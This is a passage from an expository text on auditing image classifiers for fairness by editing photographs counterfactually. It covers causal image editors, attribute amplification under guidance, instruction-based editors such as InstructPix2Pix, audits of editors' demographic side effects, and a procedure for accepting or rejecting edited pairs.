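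The encoder and generator don't reproduce a photograph exactly, even when no attribute changes. Dash and colleagues therefore compare the edited picture with the reconstruction G(E(x, a), a) rather than with the photograph. Otherwise a lost detail in the background could change a classifier's prediction, and the auditor would mistake this for an effect of the attribute.

### Deep structural causal models

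ImageCFGen builds on *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020). Earlier causal image generators could produce new pictures under an intervention, but they could not infer the noise terms behind an existing picture. Without those terms, a program can draw an older woman, but it cannot show how the woman in a given picture would look when older.

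Pawlowski and colleagues solved this partly with normalising flows, which are learned functions that can run in both directions. A flow turns noise into an attribute value such as brain volume, and running it backwards recovers the noise from the value. They combined flows with variational inference, in which a second network estimates noise that the program cannot calculate exactly.

They tested the method on handwritten digits and brain MRI scans. In the causal graph for the scans, the volumes of the brain and its fluid-filled ventricles directly influence the image. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), the method requires a fully specified causal model with no hidden common causes. A successor, *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), spreads the latent code over several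 levels of detail. For digits it uses five, from a single point to a 32 by 32 grid.

### Tests on digits and faces

Dash and colleagues first tested ImageCFGen on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which researchers control the thickness, brightness and slant of the strokes. Thicker strokes make the digits brighter. Because the researchers know the true equations, they can compare an edited image with the correct result.

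When the team changed the thickness of digits to values such as 1, 3 and 5, the median error was 0.41, higher than the 0.25 for the method of Pawlowski and colleagues. When it changed brightness to values such as 68, 120 and 224, its median error was lower, at 10.7 compared with 12.5. When it changed one digit into another, a separate classifier recognised the intended digit in 97.3% of cases.

CelebA's photographs of celebrities have no correct edited versions to compare against, so the tests on them measured other things. In one, 66 people looked at ten pairs of pictures, each showing an edited face next to its reconstruction, and tried to pick the edited one. They got 5.15 right on average, close to the 5 expected from guessing. The edits therefore looked no less natural than the reconstructions, but the test didn't measure whether they changed the right features.

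Dash and colleagues then used the edits to test a classifier that labels faces "attractive" or "not attractive". They measured bias as the share of faces whose label changed to "attractive" minus the share whose label changed to "not attractive", and treated values between -0.05 and 0.05 as insignificant. For comparison, they brightened the pictures.

| Edit | Predictions that changed | Of these, changed to "attractive" | Bias |
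|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brighter picture | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

Pale skin raised the bias with every hair colour. Brightening changed slightly more predictions than any other edit, but about equally in both directions, so its bias was close to zero. Dash and colleagues argue that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair, yet brightening changed nearly a fifth of the predictions.

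The causal graph for this test had no arrows between hair colour, skin and the other attributes, so changing one attribute affected only the image and left the other attributes as they were. ImageCFGen therefore worked much like Joo and Kärkkäinen's generator, which also takes the attribute as a separate input.

A further test changed the age of the faces. Making them older gave a bias of −0.136, and making them younger gave 0.087. These figures combine the effect of older-looking skin with the effects of grey hair, a receding hairline and glasses on the faces that gained or lost them. An auditor who left out the arrow from age to glasses could get a different figure from the same photographs and classifier.

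Dash and colleagues call ImageCFGen an early prototype that is not suitable for deployment, because it depends on accurate knowledge of the causal graph and can fail in unknown ways. Like Kusner and colleagues, they acknowledge that data alone cannot determine which equations are true, so they assume that the true equations belong to a family in which only one set fits the data.

### Why images and labels do not determine the edit

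Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that this problem affects nearly all causal image editing. Their example uses the same shares of grey hair as above, 20% of young people and 40% of older people. Here are two causal models that both produce these shares:

- Separate causes: one coin decides whether a person has grey hair when young and lands on grey 20% of the time. An unrelated coin decides whether the person has grey hair when older and lands on grey 40% of the time.
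- Accumulating causes: one coin makes a person grey at any age, with a probability of 20%. A second coin can make only older people grey, with a probability of 25%. An older person avoids grey hair only if both coins allow it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, so 40% of older people are grey.

The two models have the same graph and produce the same photographs and labels, but they differ when we make a young man without grey hair older. Under separate causes, only the second coin matters, and he turns grey with a probability of 40%. Under accumulating causes, we already know that the first coin did not turn him grey, so the probability is 25%. A generator trained on the photographs could match them perfectly and still follow either model.

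A third model also fits the data. In it, a hidden factor influences both age and hair colour, and age has no effect on hair, so making the man older never turns his hair grey. This model has a different graph from the other two, so someone who knew the right graph could exclude it but still couldn't choose between the others.

Biological knowledge that the photographs don't provide can settle the matter. Under separate causes, 60% of young people with grey hair would not have it if they were older. If the editor assumes that ageing never restores hair colour, the share of young people without grey hair who would have it if they were older must be 25%. This assumption is implicit in the threshold equation from the example of the young woman, where a young person without grey hair has a noise term between 0.2 and 1, and a quarter of that range lies below 0.4.

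Features without labels cause a further problem. Suppose half the people of every age are smiling. In one model, age does not affect smiling. In another, changing a person's age always reverses their expression, so everyone who smiles when young would look serious when older, and vice versa. The second model is absurd, but it produces the same photographs as the first and is consistent with a graph that allows age to affect the image directly.

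### A range instead of a single answer

Pan and Bareinboim's method offers a weaker guarantee. The user chooses a "care set" of labelled features that matter for the purpose. If the graph is right and the generator matches the data perfectly, the method changes these features with probabilities inside the narrowest range that the graph and the data allow.

If 20 of 100 young men have grey hair, 40 might have it if they were all older. In this example, if those 40 include the 20 who are already grey, then 20 of the other 80 men, or 25%, must turn grey. If the 40 include none of the men who are already grey, then 40 of the 80, or 50%, must turn grey. The method therefore guarantees that a young man without grey hair has a probability between 25% and 50% of gaining it when he is made older. Age does not affect gender, so the range for gender is a single value, and a man must still be a man after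 his age is changed.

A range can be enough for an audit. Suppose older-looking skin lowers a hiring classifier's score by 0.04, grey hair lowers it by another 0.08, and between 25% and 50% of young people without grey hair would have it if they were older. For this group, becoming older lowers the score by an average of between 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.06 and 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.08. An audit using an editor that changes the skin but always preserves the hair would measure a drop of only 0.04.

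Pan and Bareinboim tested the method on coloured digits, some with a blue bar across the top. Higher digits were more often red, but only because a hidden cause influenced both digit and colour. The digit did affect the bar, which was rarer on higher digits. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore leave the digit red and have at least a 66% chance of removing the bar.

Only their method stayed inside the range. A plain generator often changed the colour, because it had learned the correlation, and rarely removed the bar. A second baseline, which treated features as independent, kept both the colour and the bar. A third used a causal graph but could not represent hidden common causes, and did not preserve the colour.

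Pan and Bareinboim also tried the method on a collection of celebrity faces in which 71% of the young people are women and 66% of the older people are men. In their examples, the rival methods sometimes turned a woman into a man when making her older, whereas theirs preserved gender and often greyed the hair. A few examples can't show how often the method succeeds. The guarantee requires a generator that matches the data perfectly, which no generator trained on a finite collection does. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything outside the care set, such as the smile.

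### Attribute amplification

An editor can also fail to follow a sensible causal graph. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studies one such failure, attribute amplification, in which changing one attribute also strengthens others that were meant to stay fixed. For example, adding a disease to a woman's X-ray might also make it look more typically female.

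Training can cause a generator to exaggerate attributes that were meant to stay unchanged. Xia and others found this problem in 2024 in the 2023 successor to deep structural causal models, whose generator was fine-tuned with the help of attribute predictors. Such training favours pictures whose attributes a predictor can easily recognise, so it can push the generator to exaggerate all of them, including the unchanged ones.

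In diffusion models, amplification can also arise during editing. A causal editor based on diffusion runs the generating steps backwards, with the person's real attributes as input, until the picture has become noise. This noise serves as the latent code. The editor then runs the steps forwards with the new attributes. On its own this often produces a weak edit, so editors add classifier-free guidance. At every step, the network estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the attributes and once without them, and the editor exaggerates the difference:

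ε = ε(∅) + ω × [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

Here ε(c) is the estimate with the list of attributes c, ε(∅) is the estimate with an empty list, and ω is the strength of the guidance. The formula gives ε(c) at ω = 1 and triples the influence of the attributes at ω = 3. But c contains all the attributes, not just the one that changed. If the edit adds fluid around the lungs to an X-ray of a Black woman, guidance at ω = 3 also triples the influence of "Black" and "female".

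Xia and colleagues divide the attributes into two groups. The affected group contains the edited attribute and everything it causes according to the graph, and the invariant group contains the rest. Each group gets its own strength:

ε = ε(∅) + ω₁ × [ε(c₁) − ε(∅)] + ω₂ × [ε(c₂) − ε(∅)]

The list c₁ contains only the affected attributes, and c₂ contains only the invariant ones. Suppose that for one pixel the estimate is 0.50 without attributes, 0.60 with the finding alone, and 0.54 with sex and race alone. With ω₁ = 3 and ω₂ = 1.2, the finding contributes 3 × 0.10 = 0.30, and sex and race contribute 1.2 × 0.04 = 0.048. If the influences of the two groups add up, sex and race would contribute 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 under ordinary guidance at strength 3.

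The derivation assumes that the two groups are independent given the noisy image. The method works with an already trained model, but each step needs three estimates instead of two.

### Results on X-rays and faces

Xia and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They edited the X-rays to add or remove fluid around the lungs, then used attribute classifiers to measure how clearly each attribute appeared in the edited image. The first three columns below give the classifiers' AUC. A higher figure for sex or race means that the patient's own sex or race has become more pronounced, not that it has switched. The last column gives the average difference from the original X-ray after the edit was reversed.

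| Guidance | Finding | Sex | Race | Difference after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ω = 1) | 80.8% | 94.6% | 78.3% | 0.134 |
| Ordinary (ω = 3) | 98.6% | 99.9% | 93.8% | 0.244 |
| Factored (ω₁ = 3, ω₂ = 1.2) | 99.6% | 95.2% | 79.3% | 0.154 |

Compared with an edit without guidance, ordinary guidance raised the AUC for race by 15.5 points, although the edit was not meant to change race. Factored guidance raised it by only 1.0 point and made the finding slightly clearer. On real X-rays, the same race classifier had an AUC of 86.4%. The samples may differ, but the comparison suggests that ordinary guidance made race easier to recognise than it is in real images, while edits with factored guidance or no guidance lost some of the cues.

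For a fairness audit, the reverse edit matters more: it changes race and should preserve the disease. Ordinary guidance raised the AUC for the finding from 90.4% to 99.4%, while factored guidance raised it only to 91.7%. With ordinary guidance, an auditor would test a disease classifier on X-rays that made the presence or absence of disease unusually obvious. A classifier that misses subtle disease in one racial group might then pass.

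The result was similar for mammograms. Some show circular skin markers, which are unrelated to breast density. Changing the density with ordinary guidance at strength 3 raised the AUC for the markers by 5.3 points, and in one example extra circles appeared. With factored guidance, the AUC fell by 1.3 points.

On celebrity faces, ordinary guidance sometimes changed attributes that a causal edit should leave alone. In one example, adding a smile also made the person look older and gave them glasses. Across 1,000 faces, changing the smile at strength 3 raised the AUC for age by 11.7 points and for gender by 3.0 points. With factored guidance, the AUC fell by 1.0 point for age and 1.5 points for gender.

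A 2025 generator by Rasal and colleagues, which adds a second code for the image's overall content, did not solve the problem in this comparison. After a smile edit was reversed, the image differed from the original by 0.221, which was better than 0.263 with ordinary guidance but worse than 0.177 with factored guidance. The AUC for gender still rose by 3.0 points.

Factored guidance worked less well when the attributes were correlated. When Xia and colleagues changed age at strength 3, the AUC for gender fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, so the edit made some people's gender less clear. Being young and being male have a correlation of −0.33 in this dataset, so the model has probably learned that older faces tend to be male. If so, a strong push towards "old" also pushes women towards looking male. At an age strength of 2.5, raising ω₂ from 1.2 to 1.5 brought the AUC for gender back to slightly above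 its starting level, but it also weakened the change of age, lowering the AUC for age from 81.8% to 78.5%.

### Who draws the graph

In all these systems, people supply the graph. Dash and colleagues ask the user for it. Pan and Bareinboim base theirs on general knowledge, such as that ageing tends to grey the hair. Xia and colleagues took their chest X-ray graph from the 2023 model, in which age influences the finding, and assumed that race, sex and the finding were independent. The correlations among these three were small, at most 0.15 in absolute value. For faces, they attributed the correlation between age and gender to how the image collection was assembled, and also treated the two as independent.

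The consequences of a mistake depend on what is wrong with the graph:

| Mistake | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | None from age to hair colour | Older faces keep young hair, and the audit misses the effect of grey hair |
| Unjustified arrow | From age to glasses | Some older faces gain glasses, and the audit counts their effect as an effect of age |
| Reversed arrow | From open mouth to smiling, when smiling opens the mouth | Opening the mouth can add a smile |
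| Missing common cause | None behind digit and colour | Changing the digit can change its colour |

An auditor may not be able to detect any of these mistakes from the photographs. The model in which age has no effect on hair fits the data exactly as well as the two in which it does, and its edited faces could look just as realistic. Checking whether an edit preserved the invariant attributes doesn't help either, because the graph determines which attributes those are. The auditor can repeat the test with several plausible graphs and report how much the result varies, but might not think to include the correct one.

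Researchers disagree about the causal graph for gender. Denton and colleagues declined to edit CelebA's "Male" attribute. Dash and colleagues also declined, because inconsistent social perceptions of gender make it hard to draw an unbiased graph. They criticise an earlier graph that had arrows from gender to smiling and to narrow eyes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann go further and doubt that the effects of sex can be separated from sex at all.

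Even an accurate causal graph may not describe the edit an auditor needs. In a society where race affects access to treatment, a complete graph would have a path from race through treatment to disease. Changing a patient's race in that graph might therefore produce an X-ray with a healthier or sicker lung, and a good classifier should then change its answer. To test whether the classifier reacts to race when the disease is the same, the auditor has to hold the disease fixed, even though the graph lets race affect it.

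## Editing photographs by text instruction and checking the result

Causal editors need labelled photographs and a graph, whereas an editor that follows written instructions needs only a photograph and a sentence such as "turn the man into a woman". The sentence doesn't specify which features should change and which should stay. The features that change depend on what the editor learned in training, so the auditor has to check the result.

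### From an instruction to a new picture

InstructPix2Pix, which Tim Brooks and colleagues published in 2023, is an early editor of this kind. They trained it on examples consisting of a picture, an instruction and an edited version of the picture, which they had made with other AI models. It edits a photograph in four steps:

1. Compress the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers.
2. Fill a second grid of the same size with random noise.
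3. Estimate the noise in the second grid, using the compressed photograph and the instruction as clues, and subtract part of it.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, then expand the second grid into a picture.

Every pixel of the result is therefore new. The background resembles the original only because the compressed photograph influences each step.

Like the causal diffusion editors above, InstructPix2Pix uses classifier-free guidance, here with separate weights for the photograph and the instruction:

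ε = ε(∅, ∅) + s₁ × [ε(photo, ∅) − ε(∅, ∅)] + s₂ × [ε(photo, text) − ε(photo, ∅)]

Suppose the model's estimate for one number in the grid is 0.50 with neither the photograph nor the instruction, 0.60 with the photograph alone and 0.62 with both. With s₁ = 1.8 and s₂ = 7.5, the result is 0.50 + 1.8 × (0.60 − 0.50) + 7.5 × (0.62 − 0.60) = 0.83. A larger s₁ keeps the picture closer to the original, and a larger s₂ strengthens the edit. But s₂ also amplifies everything else the model associates with the instruction. If the women in its training pictures usually wore make-up, an instruction to produce a woman will tend to add make-up too when s₂ is large, much like attribute amplification in causal editors.

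### Confining the change with a mask

A mask limits the edit to one region. It is a grid M with a 1 for each pixel that may change and a 0 for each pixel that may not. The simplest method edits the whole picture and then restores the original outside the region:

new pixel = M × edited pixel + (1 − M) × original pixel

This can leave a visible seam. Inpainting models avoid it by taking the mask as an input and generating the new region to fit its surroundings.

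*Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2024) automates the choice of which region to edit. One model marks the people in a picture, another marks skin, and the mask covers the pixels both mark, plus a thin margin. An inpainting model then fills the mask from a short prompt such as "A photo of a woman". Faces and hands change, while hair, clothing and background stay the same. Earlier methods masked the whole person, which allowed the generator's gender stereotypes to affect the clothing. Sirotkin and colleagues made a male and a female version of each of 606,041 web pictures of people.

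A mask controls where the picture changes but not how much it changes there. In the team's tests on real photographs, CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, recognised the gender of 78% of men and 93% of women, a gap of 14 points. In the masked edits it recognised 92% of men and 97% of women, a gap of 5 points. The edited people were probably more typical of their gender than real people are, so an audit based on them would have understated CLIP's difficulty with men.

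### Making CelebA-CF and LFW-CF

Sangwon Jung, Sumin Yu and colleagues used InstructPix2Pix to make two sets of edited pairs for *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* CelebA-CF uses test photographs from CelebA, and LFW-CF uses news photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The instruction was "turn the woman into a man" or "turn the man into a woman". The editor ran for 50 steps with the weights from the example above and produced 256-by-256-pixel images.

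The team edited 720 photographs from CelebA, balanced by sex and blond hair, and 632 from LFW, balanced by sex and smiling. Blond hair and smiling were the labels that classifiers would later predict, so the edits had to leave them unchanged.

To define a correct change of sex for judging the edits, the team had the language model GPT-4o list 20 masculine and feminine visual features. With advice from fairness experts, they chose nine: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, fullness of the lips and hairline. They left out hair length because they considered it correlated with sex but not caused by it.

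They then added make-up as a tenth feature, although it is not a sex characteristic. Most of the women in the two collections wear make-up, and the editor tended to remove it when turning a woman into a man. If annotators had treated this as a mistake, they would have rejected pairs for that reason alone. As a result, a pair can differ in make-up as well as in sex. Denton and colleagues' smile classifier was sensitive to make-up, so an auditor who tested it on such pairs could mistake this for sensitivity to sex.

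Five annotators compared each original with its edited version. They considered whether the ten features had changed correctly and whether the rest of the face had stayed the same, and marked the pair "correct" or "incorrect". The team kept pairs with at least three "correct" votes:

| | Edited | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-CF | 720 | 230 | 32% |
| LFW-CF | 632 | 144 | 23% |

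Among the CelebA pairs, annotators rejected 57% of the edits that started from a woman and 80% of those that started from a man. A set that was half women before filtering was therefore about two-thirds women afterwards. For LFW, the reported rejection rates are 70% and 69%, which are inconsistent with the overall rejection rate of 77%.

Any rate measured on the accepted pairs describes only faces that the editor could change successfully. The other 490 CelebA photographs may have had unusual poses, lighting or features, and a classifier might treat such faces differently.

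Five new annotators then checked the accepted pairs. By majority vote, they judged that sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA-CF pairs and 98.6% of the LFW-CF pairs. They also found that the edits had preserved blond hair, grey hair and smiling in an average of 96.0% of cases in CelebA-CF and 93.8% in LFW-CF. Jung and colleagues chose these three attributes because many others, such as a big nose, are too subjective.

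The share of pairs with at least one unwanted change can be higher than those averages. If each of the three attributes changed in 4.0% of the CelebA-CF pairs, the share is 4% if the errors all fall on the same pairs and 12% if they all fall on different pairs. For LFW-CF the range is 6% to 19%. An ordinary hair-colour classifier changed its answer on about 10% of the CelebA-CF pairs. Editing errors of this size could account for a good part of that figure, because the classifier's new answer is correct if the edit really changed blond hair to brown.

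### Editing only the face in FOCUS

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, used a newer editor, Google's Nano Banana Pro, and a much longer instruction. They chose eight photographs for each of six occupations (CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer) and made ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders. Their dataset, FOCUS, has 480 edited images.

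The instruction was the same each time except for the target group. It told the editor to change mainly the skin and features of the face, and to keep the expression, apparent age, body, clothes, lighting, camera angle and background. It allowed small changes to hair and accessories where the new face would otherwise look wrong. There was no mask, so only the wording limited what the editor changed.

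Chen and colleagues therefore measured where the pictures had changed. They used a face detector to locate the face and found that the average difference per pixel was 0.141 inside it and 0.022 outside. But the area outside the face is usually much larger. If the face fills a tenth of the picture, the total change is 0.1 × 0.141 = 0.014 inside and 0.9 × 0.022 = 0.020 outside, so more than half lies outside the face. Some of that may be slight variation from redrawing every pixel, which no viewer would notice. The average alone doesn't show whether the change is this kind of variation or something visible, such as a new collar or a longer haircut.

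GPT-4o then labelled a subset of the images. Its labels matched the intended race in 97.9% of them and the intended gender in all of them. This supports the claim that the target attribute is visible, but the labels came from another model, and the test did not cover whether anything else had changed.

In a separate check, Chen and colleagues used a model to label each face as smiling, neutral or serious. The expression in 12.1% of the versions differed from the most common one among versions of the same photograph, even though the instruction was to keep the expression.

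### What a face-only edit leaves out

Editing only the face makes it easier to attribute a changed prediction to the face, but much of the information about gender is in other parts of the photograph. In the everyday photographs that Meister and colleagues studied, a classifier recognised gender almost as well with the face covered as with it visible. So a classifier that relies on hair, build and clothes can make the same prediction before and after a face-only edit, yet still treat men and women differently in ordinary photographs.

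The edit also creates combinations that are rare in real photographs, such as a man's face above a woman's blouse, just as toggling sex in the census table produces a female husband. A classifier may respond to the odd combination rather than to the change in gender.

FOCUS allows a rough test of whether mismatched faces and bodies affect the results. Chen and colleagues asked a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures, to choose a salary bracket for each person. They then compared the versions in which the new face matched the original person's gender with those in which it did not. The predicted salary was 11.2% higher for men than for women in the matching versions and 14.8% higher in the others. They concluded that mismatched faces and bodies were not the main source of the gap.

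The two figures also allow an estimate of how much the rest of the picture mattered. Let F be the effect of a male face and B the effect of a photograph that originally showed a man, with his body and clothes. In the matching versions, men's faces appear in men's photographs, so the gap is F + B. In the others, men's faces appear in women's photographs, so it is F − B. If the two effects simply add up, then

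F = (11.2 + 14.8) / 2 = 13.0 points
B = (11.2 − 14.8) / 2 = −1.8 points

Almost all of the gap came from the face. But the 48 photographs show people dressed for the same few jobs, so it is probably harder to tell gender from their clothes than from ordinary clothes. B could be much larger in holiday pictures.

An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier reacts to facial features can edit only the face. To learn how the classifier treats people seen as women, the auditor needs edits that also change hair and clothes, or photographs of real women.

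### How editors fail

Annotators rejected more edits of men than of women in CelebA, which suggests that an editor's reliability can depend on who is in the picture. Two audits from 2026 measured this directly. They tested edits that were not meant to change sex or race and looked for side effects, which makes them a good guide to what else an edit might change.

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three image editors on 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. Each editor applied 20 instructions to every portrait, which produced 5,040 results in all. Ten instructions asked for an occupation, such as a senior executive or a cleaner, and ten for a sign of vulnerability, such as a wheelchair. None mentioned race, ethnicity, skin tone or gender. Two vision-language models scored each result from 1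 to 5 for how well the editor had followed the instruction and for changes in skin tone, race, gender and age.

Skin became lighter in 62% to 71% of the results, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. The next table shows how often a person's apparent race became at least ambiguous (a race-change score of 3 or more).

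| Person in the portrait | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |

All three editors almost always preserved the apparent race of White people. The order of the other groups varies, and each group contains only 12 portraits, so a few unusual faces could change a group's result by several points.

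An edit meant to change only sex might therefore also lighten the skin, and do so more often for darker-skinned people. A classifier that reacted to the lighter skin would then seem to an auditor to react to sex, and more strongly for some racial groups than for others.

Editors also failed to carry out some instructions. Step1X-Edit made little or none of the requested change in 21.6% of cases, FLUX.2-dev in 6.2% and Qwen-Image-Edit in 3.0%. In a fairness audit, such failures make a classifier look fairer than it is, because its predictions for two nearly identical pictures are usually the same. If a classifier's prediction changes on 10% of successful edits and the editor fails on 21.6% of instructions, the auditor will measure a change rate of about 7.8%.

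The scoring models were also biased. Seo and colleagues recruited 30 people to rate 1,000 pictures, with three ratings for each. On the 500 pictures that came from the original instructions, people gave the editors lower marks than the models did for carrying out the request, for example 2.97 rather than 3.90 for Step1X-Edit. People also saw less skin lightening, with average scores between 3.18 and 3.22 on a scale where 3 means no change, compared with 3.46 to 3.64 from the models. People's ratings still differed significantly between racial groups, so the pattern is real, but the models' scores probably exaggerate its size.

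Adding a description of the person's skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips and hair to the instruction seemed to help. For FLUX.2-dev, the team reported that this lowered the race-change score by 1.48 points for Black people and 0.06 for White people. These sizes can't be right for the whole sample, because the reported reductions average 0.87 points across the seven groups and the editor's average score was only 1.62 to begin with, on a scale that starts at 1. Human raters also saw less change in identity, which supports the direction of the effect. The added description made the editors less likely to carry out the requested change, and their score for doing so fell by 0.43 points on average.

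Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, examined simpler requests in far greater numbers. They used six editors to produce about a million images from about 1,000 celebrity photographs, half from CelebA and half from CelebSET, a smaller collection with labels for skin tone. Each photograph went through sequences of four instructions about hair, glasses, hats or the direction of the head.

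A face recognition model compared each result with other photographs of the same celebrity to measure whether the person remained recognisable. For most editors, the similarity score was on average 22% to 33% lower over the four edits than at the start. Changing the direction of the head usually lowered the score most. Qwen-Edit lowered it by 45% on CelebSET, and FLUX.1-dev, designed mainly to generate pictures, lowered it by more than 80% on both collections.

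Nair and colleagues counted unrequested changes by having a vision-language model describe eight aspects of each face before and after every edit, including hair colour, hairstyle, beard and glasses. The editors averaged about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. FLUX.1-dev raised this average, and the others made between 14 and 28. Some changes followed a pattern, such as when several editors also straightened the hair or turned it brown after being asked for a bob cut.

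The table gives unrequested changes per 100 instructions when the sequences mixed all kinds of request.

| Editor | Women (CelebA) | Men (CelebA) | Light-skinned men (CelebSET) | Dark-skinned men (CelebSET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kontext-Pro | 18.5 | 28.3 | 24.3 | 41.4 |
| Nano Banana | 14.2 | 21.9 | 21.5 | 39.0 |
| Bagel-Edit | 16.3 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen-Edit | 22.4 | 33.3 | 31.6 | 52.1 |

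Editors also made more unrequested changes to older faces in most cases. Part of the difference between men and women may come from the choice of aspects, since two of the eight, beard and moustache, mostly concern men, but this can't explain the difference between light-skinned and dark-skinned men. Errors in the automatic descriptions might explain it, because these matched human descriptions only 80% of the time. If the describing model made more inconsistent mistakes on darker faces, its descriptions would include changes that never happened.

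Even perfect descriptions would cover only those eight aspects. For example, when Nair and colleagues asked Qwen-Edit for a toothbrush moustache, it often drew a toothbrush, and their method had no category for this error.

### Why an attribute classifier is not enough

A quick way to check an edit is to run an attribute classifier on the new picture and accept the edit if the predicted label has changed from "man" to "woman", but the label can change while the person looks exactly the same.

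*NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests neural networks for discrimination. In a table, it changes the value of the sensitive attribute. For photographs, Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise gender or race and altered the pixels until its prediction changed. They then treated the altered picture as the same face with a different gender or race.

The alteration uses a standard technique for fooling image classifiers:

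Δ = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

J measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and ∇ₓJ shows whether raising each colour value in the picture x would make the answer more or less wrong. The program shifts every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that makes the answer more wrong.

Small shifts can have a large effect because there are so many of them. The pictures in NeuronFair measure 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 12,288 values. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and labels the picture "man" if the total is above zero. Shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 12,288 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.23. A picture confidently labelled "man", with a total of 1, then falls to −0.23 and is labelled "woman". On the usual scale from 0 to 255, each colour value has moved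 by less than three steps, which a viewer would hardly notice.

The gender and race classifiers in NeuronFair were between 92.8% and 94.4% accurate on ordinary photographs. They could still misclassify the altered ones, because the program generated the alterations specifically to exploit the classifiers' weaknesses.

The program used these alterations to test face detectors, which decide whether a picture contains a face. If the detector's output changed along with the gender classifier's, NeuronFair recorded a case of discrimination. But the classifier shared most of its layers with the detector being tested, so an alteration that disturbed those layers enough to change one output could easily change the other. Such a case shows that the detector is unstable, but gives little reason to believe it works less well for women.

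An auditor can accidentally produce a milder version of the problem with a diffusion editor, even though the editor isn't designed to fool a classifier. Suppose the classifier mistakes 5% of unchanged men for women, and the auditor generates ten versions of each man's photograph and keeps any that the classifier labels as a woman. If the mistakes are independent, at least one version will pass for about 40% of the photographs (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even if the editor changes nothing about the person's sex. The problem also arises if the developers trained the editor with the same classifier. A classifier can help to discard obvious failures, but people have to judge the rest.

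### Accepting or rejecting an edited pair

The checks behind CelebA-CF and FOCUS and the failures in the two audits suggest a procedure with five tests:

1. The attribute has changed. Show the edited picture on its own to people who have not seen the original, and ask them what sex, race or age they perceive.
2. Other attributes have stayed the same. Ask about each of them in both pictures, beginning with the one the classifier has to predict. For a smile classifier, a pair in which the smile has changed is useless.
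3. The person is still recognisable. Compare the two pictures with a face recognition model and also ask people.
4. The change is confined to the intended region. Measure the total change outside it as well as the average, and look at the pairs with the largest values.
5. People agree. Fix the number of votes for acceptance in advance, and have a second group check the accepted pairs.

For the second test, the auditor's causal graph determines which attributes should stay the same.

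The third test needs a lenient threshold when the edit changes sex or race. Liang and colleagues found that face recognition models are much better at telling two people apart when the people differ in race or gender. A correct change of sex will therefore lower the similarity score even if everything else about the face stays the same, and a threshold designed for two ordinary photographs of one person could reject the best edits.

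The second group of annotators matters most when the editor often fails. Suppose 500 of 720 edits are bad, and each annotator approves a bad edit 20% of the time and a good one 80% of the time. If the five annotators judge independently, a bad edit has a 5.8% chance of getting at least three votes, and a good one has a 94.2% chance. The auditor will accept about 29 bad edits and 207 good ones, so 12% of the accepted edits are bad. If annotators tend to miss the same errors, such as lighter skin, they will approve more bad edits.

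The auditor should also report the share of accepted edits for each group. If 43% of women's photographs pass but only 20% of men's, as in CelebA-CF, an average over all accepted pairs mostly reflects edits from female to male. Calculating the result separately for each direction of editing avoids this.

### Comparing with a placebo edit

Even accepted pairs contain small unintended differences, such as smoother skin or a slightly blurred background. To measure their effect, the auditor can run the same editor on the same photographs with a request that does not change the attribute, such as redrawing a woman's face as a woman's face. This edit serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial.

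Some of the methods above come close to this. Sirotkin and colleagues generated a male and a female version of each photograph, so one of the two usually keeps the person's original gender. Chen and colleagues compared edited versions with each other rather than with the original, so that the editor had processed both pictures. For the same reason, Dash and colleagues compared their causal edits with a reconstruction.

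Suppose an auditor edits 1,000 photographs to change the person's sex, and a classifier's prediction flips on 80 of them. The counterfactual disparity (CD) is this share, 8%. With the placebo edit, the prediction flips on 50 photographs, or 5%. The difference of 3 percentage points is not necessarily the effect of sex.

That conclusion depends on how often the side effects of the real edit change the prediction. Call this rate e, and let c be the CD that the auditor would have measured with perfect counterfactual images. A side effect can cause a flip that a perfect edit would not have caused. It can also hide one, by pushing the prediction back after the change of sex has moved it. The true value can therefore lie on either side of the measured one:

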